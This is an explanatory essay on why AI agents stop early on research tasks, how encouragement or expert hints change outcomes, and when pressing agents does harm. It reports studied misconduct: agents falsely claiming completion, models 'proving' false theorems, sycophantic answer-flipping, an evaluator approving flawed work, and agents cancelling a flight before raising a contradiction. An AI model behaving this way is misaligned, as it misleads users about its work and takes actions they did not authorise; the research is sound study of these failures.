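In one comparison, a single agent and the full harness each built a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game did not respond to the player. The harness produced a playable game, with some faults, at more than 20 times the cost. The harness also had a planning agent that turned the one-sentence request into a list of 16 features, so the evaluator alone does not explain the better result.

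In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems, then decided they weren't serious and approved the work. This is much the same failure that Fei and colleagues describe, so using a second agent isn't enough by itself. Rajasekaran needed several rounds of prompt changes to make the evaluator strict enough, but found this much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model already handled well, but remained useful for harder ones.

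Chen and Arifuzzaman's experiment also fits this explanation, since self-criticism added little there.

### When the agent can do no better

An agent may also stop because it has tried every approach it can come up with, and further attempts would mostly repeat them. Such a stop isn't premature. In that case, encouragement, a fresh context or an outside check should not improve the result, but a stronger model or new information could.

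*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, offers some support for this. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called the finish tool while required work was still open, and 219 reached the limit on actions. The agents had nearly always started the work. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the extreme case, as all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit.

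The paper concludes that agents mainly fail to finish because they don't find the route to the required outcome. It also suggests that a larger action budget probably wouldn't help the models that stop early. If so, those agents needed to know what to do next, though an agent may fail to find a route because it stopped looking.

Some of the agents probably didn't realise that work remained. Agents clearly claimed completion in 717 closing summaries, but 233 (32%) of these came from runs that had not achieved all the required outcomes. An outside check could at least have shown those agents what was missing.

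The training on the Tower of Hanoi provides more direct evidence, since the trained model gave up less often at seven disks but still failed nearly every time. Similarly, o1's score on PaperBench barely improved when it had three times as many hours to work.

The evidence against this explanation is that the same model sometimes does better after a change that supplies no technical knowledge. Mythos made progress on AES after messages that contained no cryptographic ideas, so it had not reached the limit of its ability when it first refused. But one such success is weak evidence of how often refusals are wrong.

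### Why several causes can act together

The explanations concern different parts of a run, so they can all be true of the same agent. For example, an agent asked to improve a well-known mathematical bound might aim low because the problem has a reputation for being hard. It might then find a small improvement that passes a test it wrote itself, and treat this as enough. When it reviews its work, it might notice a gap in the proof but submit without fixing it, because its context seems nearly full and nothing requires a fix.

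Giving this agent a fresh context might not change the result, because the agent would still aim for a small improvement. Telling it that a large improvement exists might not help either if its context really is full. A remedy can therefore fail even when it removes a real cause.

Context limits and grading can also combine to make models stop early. According to Anthropic's system card, agents increasingly reach their context limits during reinforcement learning. If those attempts get poor grades, training may teach the model to finish early whenever it expects a long task.

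Some remedies could also work for more than one reason. Fulcrum's statement about achievable scores gave the agent both information and encouragement, and may also have changed what it thought the grader would accept. A handoff clears the context, but it also brings in an agent that didn't produce the earlier work and may judge it more strictly. Cognition's larger context window is better evidence about the cause, because it changed little except how much room the agent appeared to have.

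| Explanation | What should help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The literature makes the problem look hopeless | A statement that success is possible, or a disguised version of the problem | Practitioners' impression. Fulcrum's test of such a statement used a task with no literature |
| The agent does only what it expects a grader to accept | An outside check that is stricter than the agent expects | Practitioner's impression from Fu. Højmark and colleagues tested reward-seeking by intervention, but not stopping |
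| The context is long or seems nearly full | A fresh context, or more apparent room | Practitioners' reports from Cognition and Anthropic. Training by Igbinedion and colleagues reduced anxiety, with small gains on the puzzle |
| Nothing makes the agent act on its own review | An outside check that can reject the work | Observed by Fei and colleagues, who tested no remedy. Anthropic's evaluator helped in a few cases, alongside other changes |
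| The agent can do no better | A stronger model or new information | Tested indirectly: less giving up brought almost no gain on the hardest puzzles. Mythos on AES is a counterexample |

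## What changes when an expert supplies an idea

An agent that has tried everything it can think of needs a new idea. An expert might supply one, but a message such as "keep going" doesn't. People who say they guided a model, though, can mean anything from sending it a friendly message to giving it the main step of a proof.

A small problem makes the differences easier to see. Suppose someone asks an agent to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The expression factors into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), which are three consecutive numbers. One of them must be a multiple of 3 and at least one must be even, so the product is divisible by 6. If the agent gives up before it tries factoring, "you can do this" might keep it working but gives it no method. An expert could do more:

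| Type of guidance | Example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | "Prove it for 6. Forget about 12." | Saves work on a false statement, since n = 2 gives exactly 6, and sets what counts as finished |
| Naming a method | "Try factoring." | Removes most other approaches from the search |
| Giving a warm-up | "First show that n² − n is always even." | Lets the agent find the trick with two consecutive numbers and reuse it with three |
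| Pointing out an error | "You only covered even n." | Reopens a run that the agent had ended, at the place that needs work |
| Recognising a useful idea | "The rest is muddled, but your third line is the proof." | Saves a result that people might have thrown away |

Naming a method narrows the search most, so it also does the most harm if the method is wrong. A warm-up problem is less risky because the agent loses little if it doesn't help. If the agent solves it, it may also rate its chances on the full problem higher. When an expert recognises an idea, the agent has already stopped, so this doesn't affect the search unless the expert sends the idea back for more work.

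Choosing a target falls between encouragement and technical help. The researcher on the AES project moved Mythos from six rounds to seven with a message that contained no cryptography but changed what Mythos worked on.

### Encouragement and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros (points where the function equals zero) that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line. Nobody has proved this, but mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

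Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself, a much harder task. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked.

Sumner opened the second session by asking for a "big leap of faith", and Claude declined. It replied that each of the 106 ideas that had survived its earlier review was a restatement of a known theorem, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, a finite numerical check or close to a tautology, and that it could not fix this "by believing harder".

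Sumner pressed again, and Claude agreed to make a full attempt on the understanding that it would honestly report whatever held up. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. By Anthropic's count, two of these developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, and 30 tried and failed to develop new ideas. The rest checked the arguments or helped write the paper.

Anthropic says the encouragement "seems to have helped Claude overcome some initial skepticism". It suggests that Claude may have been sceptical because it had learned in training that open problems are difficult and AI models are limited. The AES researcher gave the same explanation, just as tentatively.

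Claude never proved the Riemann hypothesis, so its refusal was right about the target, but continuing was still worthwhile because the search produced a different result. An agent's belief about whether a task is feasible can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to when to stop. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research, not only solve specific problems that people give it.

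### What Sumner's other messages did

Anthropic describes Sumner's input as mostly encouragement. According to the resulting paper, whose listed author is Claude (2026), he "posed the problem and guided the investigation". The annotated transcripts in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) support something in between. He supplied no mathematics, but some of his messages did more than encourage:

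| When | What Sumner wrote | What Claude did next |
|---|---|---|
| First session | "Take a real stab" at the hypothesis | Tried 650 ideas without success |
| Start of the second session | Take a "big leap of faith" | Declined, then began a broad search when pressed |
| 3 August, evening | Picked one of Claude's proposals and asked for "more ideas and directions" | Listed seven directions and started agents on four, one of which reached 50% |
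| 4 August, morning | "Push it to ⅔" | Identified two possible routes, one of which reached ⅔ within four hours |

The last message set a target, and a simplified version of the mathematics shows why that mattered. In a stretch with 100 zeros, any zeros off the line come in mirrored pairs. Claude used a matrix whose eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how a matrix acts) add up to about 100, while their squares add up to at most about 133. Mathematicians can calculate both totals from the prime numbers, without knowing where the zeros are.

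With those totals, at least 75 of the eigenvalues must be positive. Each zero on the line can supply only one positive eigenvalue, and so can each pair of zeros off the line. If there were 30 pairs and 40 zeros on the line, there would be at most 70 positive eigenvalues, which is too few. There can be at most 25 pairs, so at least 50 zeros must be on the line.

That result was already well above the old record, and other subagents had checked the argument overnight, so Claude could reasonably have stopped there. After Sumner's message, it identified two routes. One was to choose better test functions, but this alone would have raised the bound only from 50% to 50.66%. An agent told just to improve the bound could have counted that as success.

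The other route was to examine the pairs more closely. In the simplest case, a zero on the line adds 1 to the total of the squares, but a pair adds at least 4. With 20 pairs and 60 zeros on the line, the squares would total at least 140, which is too high. Only 16 or 17 pairs fit, so about two thirds of the zeros must be on the line. In reality, the zeros affect one another's eigenvalues, and the agent's main contribution was an inequality that accounts for this. Better test functions then raised the bound to 67.2%.

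The source of Sumner's figure of ⅔ is unclear. The published extract for that run begins with his message, so Claude may have mentioned the number earlier. The figure also matches a 1973 result by Hugh Montgomery that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Claude noted that the match was either to be expected or a sign of circular reasoning, and had more subagents check.

### Instructions that pointed the wrong way

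In these runs, the coordinating instance of Claude supplied the technical guidance in a long brief for each subagent, and some of that guidance was wrong.

In its first brief, the subagent was asked to count the matrix's negative eigenvalues, in the hope of bounding how many zeros could be off the line. After about 50 minutes, it concluded that this count would be zero in every case it could compute, so there was "nothing to fit". It kept working instead of reporting that the method had failed and ending the run, and 90 minutes later it wrote out the argument that uses positive eigenvalues.

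The second brief recommended looking at higher powers of the matrix, but the subagent found that these could not help. The coordinating instance had also tried an inequality close to the one that eventually worked, but applied it to the wrong quantity and dropped it.

The second subagent then made a similar mistake. It reported that its method could show only that a third of the zeros are both on the line and simple, meaning that they count once. Other instances of Claude later reviewed the draft and found that a slightly different use of the same inequality gives two thirds for simple zeros as well. They needed no new mathematical idea from a person to find this.

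### Human help on First Proof

In the cases above, people avoided giving technical advice or couldn't give it, but OpenAI's work on First Proof involved more of it. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions from their own research to test whether AI systems could answer them. They had already proved the answers but kept the proofs private, and gave everyone about a week to try.

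OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an unreleased model on all ten problems with "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. In doing so they named a method, though one the model had come up with itself. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

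Suggesting that a model retry a strategy could prevent an early stop. If the model drops a good approach at the first obstacle and a person notices that it was promising, the next run can start from that approach. The person needs some expertise to recognise the approach as promising, but doesn't have to invent it.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much these suggestions helped, because the model was still in training during the attempt. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, says it could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start and, in the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. A proof that followed a suggestion might have appeared anyway, because the model had improved in the meantime.

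OpenAI later added an appendix with prompts that "aim to simulate our manual interactions". Other people can use such prompts to try the same approach. But because the prompts simulate the interactions rather than record them, readers can't use them to determine which proofs depended on which messages.

OpenAI believed that five of its ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, but withdrew that claim after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. By then OpenAI had already published its attempts, so it was too late for staff to send the model back to work on the error.

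Other participants also found that they had to stay involved. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report AI solutions to two of the ten problems, both still being checked when they wrote. Their first lesson is "One prompt isn't enough". Google's team, by contrast, said its attempt involved no human intervention.

Outsiders have little way of checking such claims, so the organisers changed the procedure for a second batch of problems. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the researchers ran every query themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams, and human referees judged the answers. This procedure prevents the companies from giving undisclosed help during a run, but it doesn't measure how much an expert's help would add.

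### Choosing to look for a counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps, which are rules that send each point in space to another point. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Anyone who knows the result can recover the starting point by subtracting the square of the second number from the first.

The Jacobian determinant describes how a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. At a point where it isn't zero, the map can be undone close to that point. For the example above, it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture, from 1939, is that any map built from polynomials whose determinant is the same nonzero number at every point can be undone everywhere by another polynomial map.

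In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. As Fortune (2026) explains, the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same place. The map therefore has no inverse, so the conjecture fails in three dimensions and, as *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* notes, in all higher ones.

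Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work that led to the map. Anthropic says in a footnote that the prompt included encouragement similar to Sumner's. Neither the credit nor the footnote mentions a mathematical idea supplied by a person, though both are too brief to rule one out.

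Encouragement carries little risk on a problem like this. A wrong proof can take experts weeks to reject, but anyone with suitable software could have exposed a false counterexample from Fable by calculating the map's determinant and checking where the three points go. Ramos and colleagues had a formal verification ready within two days of the announcement.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) observes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all the most famous problems language models have solved turned out to need counterexamples. His examples include the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures, and the discovery of a non-sofic group, which he calls one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. The cycle double cover proof is an exception.

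Gowers doubts that "good at counterexamples" adequately describes the models, because they can also prove difficult theorems and because it is surprisingly hard to say what a counterexample is. His example is Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, Vinogradov found a number beyond which the statement always holds, and so refuted the claim that no such number exists. But nobody would call that number a counterexample, because all the work went into proving that every odd number above it is the sum of three primes.

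If the pattern is real, it affects how an expert should choose a target. As Wood suggested about the unit distance conjecture, believing a conjecture can keep people from disproving it, and a model trained on their papers may have the same bias. Telling the model to attempt a disproof supplies no technical method, but it changes the whole search. An expert could also have some agents try to prove the conjecture and others try to disprove it, which avoids relying on anyone's guess about the answer. Gowers expected models to keep changing so rapidly that his observations would soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August 2026.

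### A useful idea in a poor draft

Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, solved a problem from the 1960s using GPT-5.4 Pro, and he gave the model less guidance than anyone above. He gave it the problem statement "without other information", according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* also describes a single prompt. The heise online article *Creative solution* reports that Price didn't know which problem he had solved.

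The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. For example, 6, 10 and 15 form a primitive set, but 3, 10 and 15 do not, because 3 divides 15. Paul Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers n in such a set are very large, the sum of 1/(n log n) over the set can't be much more than 1.

The model's proof was badly written. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician who had worked on primitive sets for years, told Scientific American that the raw proof was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant, as The Slop reports. He and the mathematician Terence Tao then found a much cleaner version.

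*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), by Price, Lichtman and several others, develops the method. Roughly speaking, it uses a random walk from a number to one of its divisors. From 12, the walk goes to 4 with a probability of 44%, and to 6 or 3 with a probability of 28% each. These probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes. Every number on the walk divides the ones before it, so the walk can land in a primitive set at most once, which limits how large the sum can be.

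The experts did not help GPT-5.4 Pro with its search, but their work after it stopped was essential. Price had no way to judge the draft, and a reader who rejected it for its poor writing would have missed the idea. Once the mathematicians understood the method, they used it to prove another conjecture from 1966 and to write a short proof of a theorem that had taken Lichtman four years to prove.

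In this case, expert advice beforehand might have made things worse, because an expert would probably have suggested the usual method. Tao said that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They went straight to methods from analysis, while the model used the von Mangoldt function.

The unit distance problem has a similar history. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model used a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. In both cases, experts contributed most after the model had found the new approach.

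Price's success is still weak evidence that a single prompt is usually enough. He wrote that this answer took the model about 80 minutes, while another Erdős problem needed more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning. Scientific American also warns that many AI solutions to Erdős problems have turned out less original than they first appeared.

### How to test the value of a hint

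Nobody in these cases gave a model the same research problem with no hint, with a generic hint and with an expert's hint, and numbers from such a comparison still seem to be missing. The closest controlled evidence comes from Fulcrum's poetry task and Chen and Arifuzzaman's data-preparation task. Advice given at the start helped in both, but the advice was general and the tasks were not open research problems.

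A direct comparison could separate two reasons for failure. Suppose researchers gave the same problems and budget to three groups of agents and got one of these invented sets of success rates:

| | No message | "Keep going" | Expert's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 20% | 45% | 50% |
| Result B | 20% | 22% | 50% |

Result A would suggest that the agents could usually find the idea themselves but stopped too soon. In result B, persistence hardly helps, so the agents needed an expert to supply the idea.

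First Proof's format would suit this experiment because the people who set the problems already have proofs and can write hints they know are right. The experiment would need many more than ten problems, because one extra solution out of ten changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

Even then, the result could make expert advice look better than it is. An expert who knows the proof can always name the right method, but one working on an open problem has to guess. The brief for the AES project, for example, excluded the family of attacks that contained the successful one. A fairer test would also include hints that experts wrote before anyone had solved the problem, including the wrong ones.

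## When pressing an agent to continue makes results worse

A follow-up prompt that helps in one run can make the results worse in another. The agent may keep working on something it can't do, or falsely claim success because the user clearly wants it. Whether to press the agent depends on how likely these outcomes are and how much effort it takes to tell a real result from a false one.

### What another round is worth

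Suppose an agent has stopped and a company is deciding whether to pay for another round of work. In this invented example, a round costs $20. It has a 10% chance of producing a real improvement worth $1,000, a 30% chance of producing a false one that looks just as good, and a 60% chance of producing nothing. An expert can tell a real improvement from a false one for $300, or a test program can do it for $5 if the task allows it. If the company uses a false improvement without noticing, the mistake costs $500 to fix.

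| Average per round | Expert checks | Program checks | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of real improvements | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Running the agent | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 |
| Checking | −$120 | −$2 | $0 |
| Damage from false results | $0 | $0 | −$150 |
| Total | −$40 | +$78 | −$70 |

The agent claims an improvement in 40% of rounds, and three quarters of those claims are false. Another round is therefore worth paying for only if a check costs less than $200.

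Pressure might also make the agent claim an improvement when it has found none. If the chance of a false improvement rises from 30% to 50%, the total with an expert falls from −$40 to −$100, but the total with a program falls only from $78 to $77.

The company should stop at some point even if checks are cheap. If the chance of a real improvement drops to 2%, the company loses about $2 per round on average, even with the program. Each failed attempt is some evidence that the chance has dropped, so a sensible agent would become more willing to stop as failures add up.

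### Searching on with a broken tool

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. Seven agents answered questions that required combining two facts. Each agent could search a set of ten paragraphs, look up a keyword or give its answer, with at most eight actions. The researchers sometimes broke the search tool so that it returned paragraphs belonging to other questions. In some runs the tool never worked, while in others it recovered after one to three failures or broke partway through, so giving up immediately was not always right.

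After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether that result was useful or useless. When the tool was broken, the models rated 97–100% of its results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. They mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions.

Agents often could have done better by answering from memory than by continuing to search. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right, but when allowed to continue, it answered only one. Three smaller models would have succeeded 15–17% of the time by answering then, compared with at most 7% by continuing. One test awarded 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 points per search. Three more searches would therefore lose 0.15 points, which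 is more than the smaller models could expect to gain by continuing.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents more information:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Little change in two small models. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, often just before the tool would have recovered |
| A stated budget with a countdown | Small models mostly answered on the last action. With twice the budget, they waited twice as long and did no better |
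| An instruction to answer after five useless results in a row | Models followed it partly or not at all |
| A price for each search | Small models still waited for the deadline. Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question, whatever it had found |
| A running count of useless results | Small models still did not stop because of the count |
| A harness that allows only an answer after five useless results in a row | Stopping followed the evidence, and average success rose for every model |

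The information changed when the agents stopped, but mostly not what led them to stop. The researchers compared two groups of runs at the same step: those where every result so far had been useless, and those where the latest result was useless but an earlier one had helped. If repeated useless results make an agent stop, it should answer more often in the first group. Without extra information, the four open models answered 2 to 11 percentage points less often in that group. This is partly reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful has more to base an answer on. But in a separate analysis that allowed for this, further useless results still did not make the small models more likely to answer.

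The harness rule raised Haiku 4.5's average success from 50.1% to 59.8%, but Qwen2.5-7B did better with the budget stated (32.8%) than under the rule (23.7%). The rule also stopped some agents too early, lowering Qwen3-8B's success by about 21 points when the tool recovered only after five failures.

Most of these models are small, and the task is much simpler than research. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the strongest models tested, was the only one whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence without help. Still, the results suggest how agents can give up too early on research yet search for too long on this task. If an agent's decision to stop depends only weakly on what it has found, the agent will make both mistakes, and telling it to keep going will make it stop too early less often but search for too long more often.

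### When continuing does damage

Agents that send emails, delete files or move money can do more harm than wasting a few searches. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was fine to carry out, while the other was almost identical but contained a reason to refuse or ask for clarification, such as a missing detail or conflicting records.

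On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have. Each pair had one task of each kind, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. A model that could do the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second.

In one case, the user asked the agent to cancel and rebook a flight but gave contradictory rebooking instructions. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 74% of failures on tasks where the warning sign appeared only after work had begun, the agent had seen the sign and carried on, as agents did with the broken search tool.

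Liu and colleagues didn't test follow-up prompts, but an instruction to persist that was written for a mathematical proof could be dangerous here, because it tells the agent to treat an obstacle as something to get around.

In *Agentic Abstention* (2026), Luo, Wen and Wang study the same problem with tasks adapted from existing benchmarks for online shopping, command-line work and question answering. According to Liu and colleagues, some of the tasks are impossible from the start because the request is unclear or rests on a false premise, while others prove impossible only when the agent finds, for example, that the product it is looking for doesn't exist. Luo, Wen and Wang measure both whether agents stop and how quickly. Speed matters because an agent that stops only after trying everything has still used up its budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that the paper uses a fixed search budget,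 which acted as a deadline in their own experiments. An agent could therefore stop because the budget is running out rather than because it has recognised that the task is impossible.

### Proving things that are false

In mathematics, an agent under pressure may produce a proof that looks right but isn't. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured how often models do this when the statement to be proved is false. They used a model to turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false versions, and a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the changes. One original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none.

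Ten models tried 504 of these problems. GPT-5 did best but still "proved" the false statement 29.0% of the time, compared with 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. On problems that required a full proof, GPT-5's rate was 21.5% when it could solve the original version and 47.7% when it couldn't. People are most likely to press a model on problems that are hard for it, where it is also most likely to accept a false statement.

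Models were also more likely, by up to 15.6 points, to accept a false theorem when the conversation made it look as if they had proposed it themselves. This is a concern for long research runs, where an agent often suggests an intermediate claim and then tries to prove it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test with research mathematics. The test uses 87 false statements made by altering the abstracts of recent papers, and models score higher the less often they claim to have proved them. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6, which claimed a proof in the great majority of cases, 4.5%. The difference between the two OpenAI models shows how quickly this can improve, and newer models may do better.

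In both tests, the models made errors after a plain request for a proof. Nobody told them to keep trying, so neither test shows how much that pressure would add to the errors.

Some simple changes reduce false proofs. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check whether the statement was true before proving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by about 34 percentage points. Having Qwen3-4B repeatedly verify and revise its work cut its rate from 55.6% to 43.1%. Choosing answers by the models' stated confidence helped little.

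### Assuming that a proof exists

OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture told the model to assume that a proof existed instead of checking first. If the conjecture had been false, extra rounds could only have added costs and false claims.

Suppose someone gives an agent 100 conjectures with this instruction, and half of them are false. The agent correctly proves 10% of the true ones. It also produces a convincing but flawed proof for 20% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. These rates are invented:

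| | Correct proofs | Flawed proofs | Share of claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 are true | 10 | 20 | 1 in 3 |
| Only 50 are true | 5 | 30 | 1 in 7 |

The instruction also steers the agent away from looking for a counterexample, which would be a real result for the 50 false conjectures. Telling the agent that it may be able to prove or disprove the conjecture is safer, although this might encourage it less.

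### Changing a correct answer

Pressure can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) used 2,052 multiple-choice questions. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. Qwen3.5-35B changed its answer 17.5% of the time, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. These models had their reasoning modes switched off, which may have made them easier to mislead.

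Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the average rate by 7.1 points and raised GPT-5.1's rate to 30.4%. A handoff may carry a similar risk, because the new agent receives the earlier agent's notes, which may contain a persuasive mistake.

Pushback is useful if it corrects more answers than it spoils. After pushback, the two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned correct answers 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but corrected wrong ones only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At those rates, pushing back on every answer would improve accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the first answers were right.

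Larger models vary widely in how often they change their answers under pushback, and the type of message also matters. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on short moral dilemmas. They compared each message with a control in which the model had to answer again without any pushback. When a user confidently stated the opposite view, Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user only expressed doubt, the increase was 4.0 points. Haiku 4.5 was more affected by doubt (21.7 points) than by the opposite view (13.1 points). Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts.

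The models changed their answers most on dilemmas they had answered inconsistently from the start. Huang and Zhang did not score these answers as right or wrong, but they also gave the models arithmetic problems with known answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing new working. So a changed answer is weak evidence of extra effort unless the model has also done new work.

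Repeatedly challenging a model can make its answers worse. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) put models through eight rounds of pushback. Some dropped correct answers after simple questioning, and Claude 4.5 went back and forth between answers in 94 conversations, which the paper attributes to the model's reasoning getting worse under sustained pressure. GPT-5.1 was much steadier.

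A user can't rely on the model's confidence to spot these mistakes. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that abandoned a correct answer gave the wrong option a probability of about 6% before they switched and about 85% afterwards.

### Checks that don't depend on how convincing the result looks

Bad proofs used to be easier to spot because they were usually badly written too. Terence Tao told Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that "AI has broken that signal", because a model's answers look convincing whether or not they are right. Poor writing doesn't reliably show that a proof is wrong either, since the draft that solved Price's Erdős problem was poor but contained the right idea. Tao also warned that models given a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". Pressing a model harder towards a goal could make this worse.

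Pressing an agent to continue is safer when a false result will fail an objective test. Anthropic's attack on HAWK could be tested by running the code to see whether it recovered the key. The AES attack requires too much computation to run in full, and checking it took two researchers nearly a month. If an agent produced ten plausible attacks of that kind, the same two researchers could need most of a year to check them, even if all ten were wrong.

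A machine-checked proof offers similar protection. Lean checks every step and rejects a proof with a gap, however well written. Tao told Live Science that requiring AI to write proofs in a formal language "in principle, solves most of the problem". Lean's error messages also give the agent something definite to repair in another round.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. If an agent adds a condition that nothing can satisfy, Lean will accept a proof of a theorem that applies to no cases. In the research benchmark described in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a human expert checks the formal statements, and a separate tool prevents models from changing their meaning.

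Many results don't yet come with a formal proof. On that benchmark, GPT-5.5 could write complete Lean proofs for only 17.1% of 41 research problems, although some would have taken thousands of lines of code. By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing Lean material alongside ten new results in mathematics and computer science. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI said each result cost under $2,000, but not how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If it had tried 100 problems at $2,000 each, the ten successes would have cost $20,000 each.

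A reliable checker can't prevent an agent from wasting effort on a false conjecture. Lean can reject every attempted proof, but those rejections don't show that the conjecture is false. An agent told to continue until Lean accepts its proof would therefore use up its whole budget. It could finish sooner if it were allowed to search for a counterexample, or if it had to stop after using a set share of the budget.

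## What can be inferred about causes when the reasoning is hidden

When a model succeeds after someone presses it to continue, the message may not be the cause, because several other things usually change along with it and any of them could explain the success. Howlett opens an article on the cycle double cover proof by writing that "all it took was telling the artificial intelligence not to give up". Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a comment that credits the summer's results to "one guy bullying his Claude during the World Cup final". Both remarks infer a cause from the order of events.

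### What else changes along with the message

When a person replies to an agent that has stopped, the loop restarts, so the agent gets more computation whatever the reply says. The agent also gets another random attempt, because two runs from the same point can go different ways. People often change the harness or the target at the same time, and their reply can give the agent information as well as encouragement. Finally, companies mostly publish the attempts that worked.

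All five apply to the AES and cycle double cover results:

| Rival cause | AES | Cycle double cover |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | Several hundred million tokens in the next three days | Up to 64 agents at once |
| Another random attempt | Many new sessions after the refusals | OpenAI describes one run, and any earlier attempts are unknown |
| Changed harness or target | A rewritten harness, and seven rounds instead of six | The prompt itself sets out how to organise the agents |
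| Information in the message | A diagnosis of why models give up, and a suggestion to try seven rounds | The assumption that a proof exists, and a list of likely errors |
| Publication of successes | No count of the ciphers on which Mythos found nothing | No count of the conjectures on which a similar prompt failed |

Mythos rewrote the AES harness in response to the researcher's message, so the rewrite is part of the message's effect. But if the new harness made the difference, a researcher could give it to a fresh agent without the encouragement.

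The message probably got Mythos working again. More than one run had ended in refusal, and Mythos changed its setup right after reading the message, although a plain "continue" might have worked too. The evidence that its encouragement led to the attack is much weaker, because many agents worked for days in between.

For the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI published one prompt and one success, with no earlier result for comparison. The prompt combines persistence instructions, a search strategy and an assumption about the answer, so we can't tell which of them contributed to the success.

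### Luck over repeated attempts

Suppose an agent solves a certain problem in 20% of attempts, whatever anyone writes to it. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. So five attempts give at least one success 67% of the time with no effect of wording at all:

| Attempts | At least one success, if each succeeds 20% of the time | If each succeeds 3% of the time |
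|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% |
| 2 | 36% | 6% |
| 3 | 49% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |

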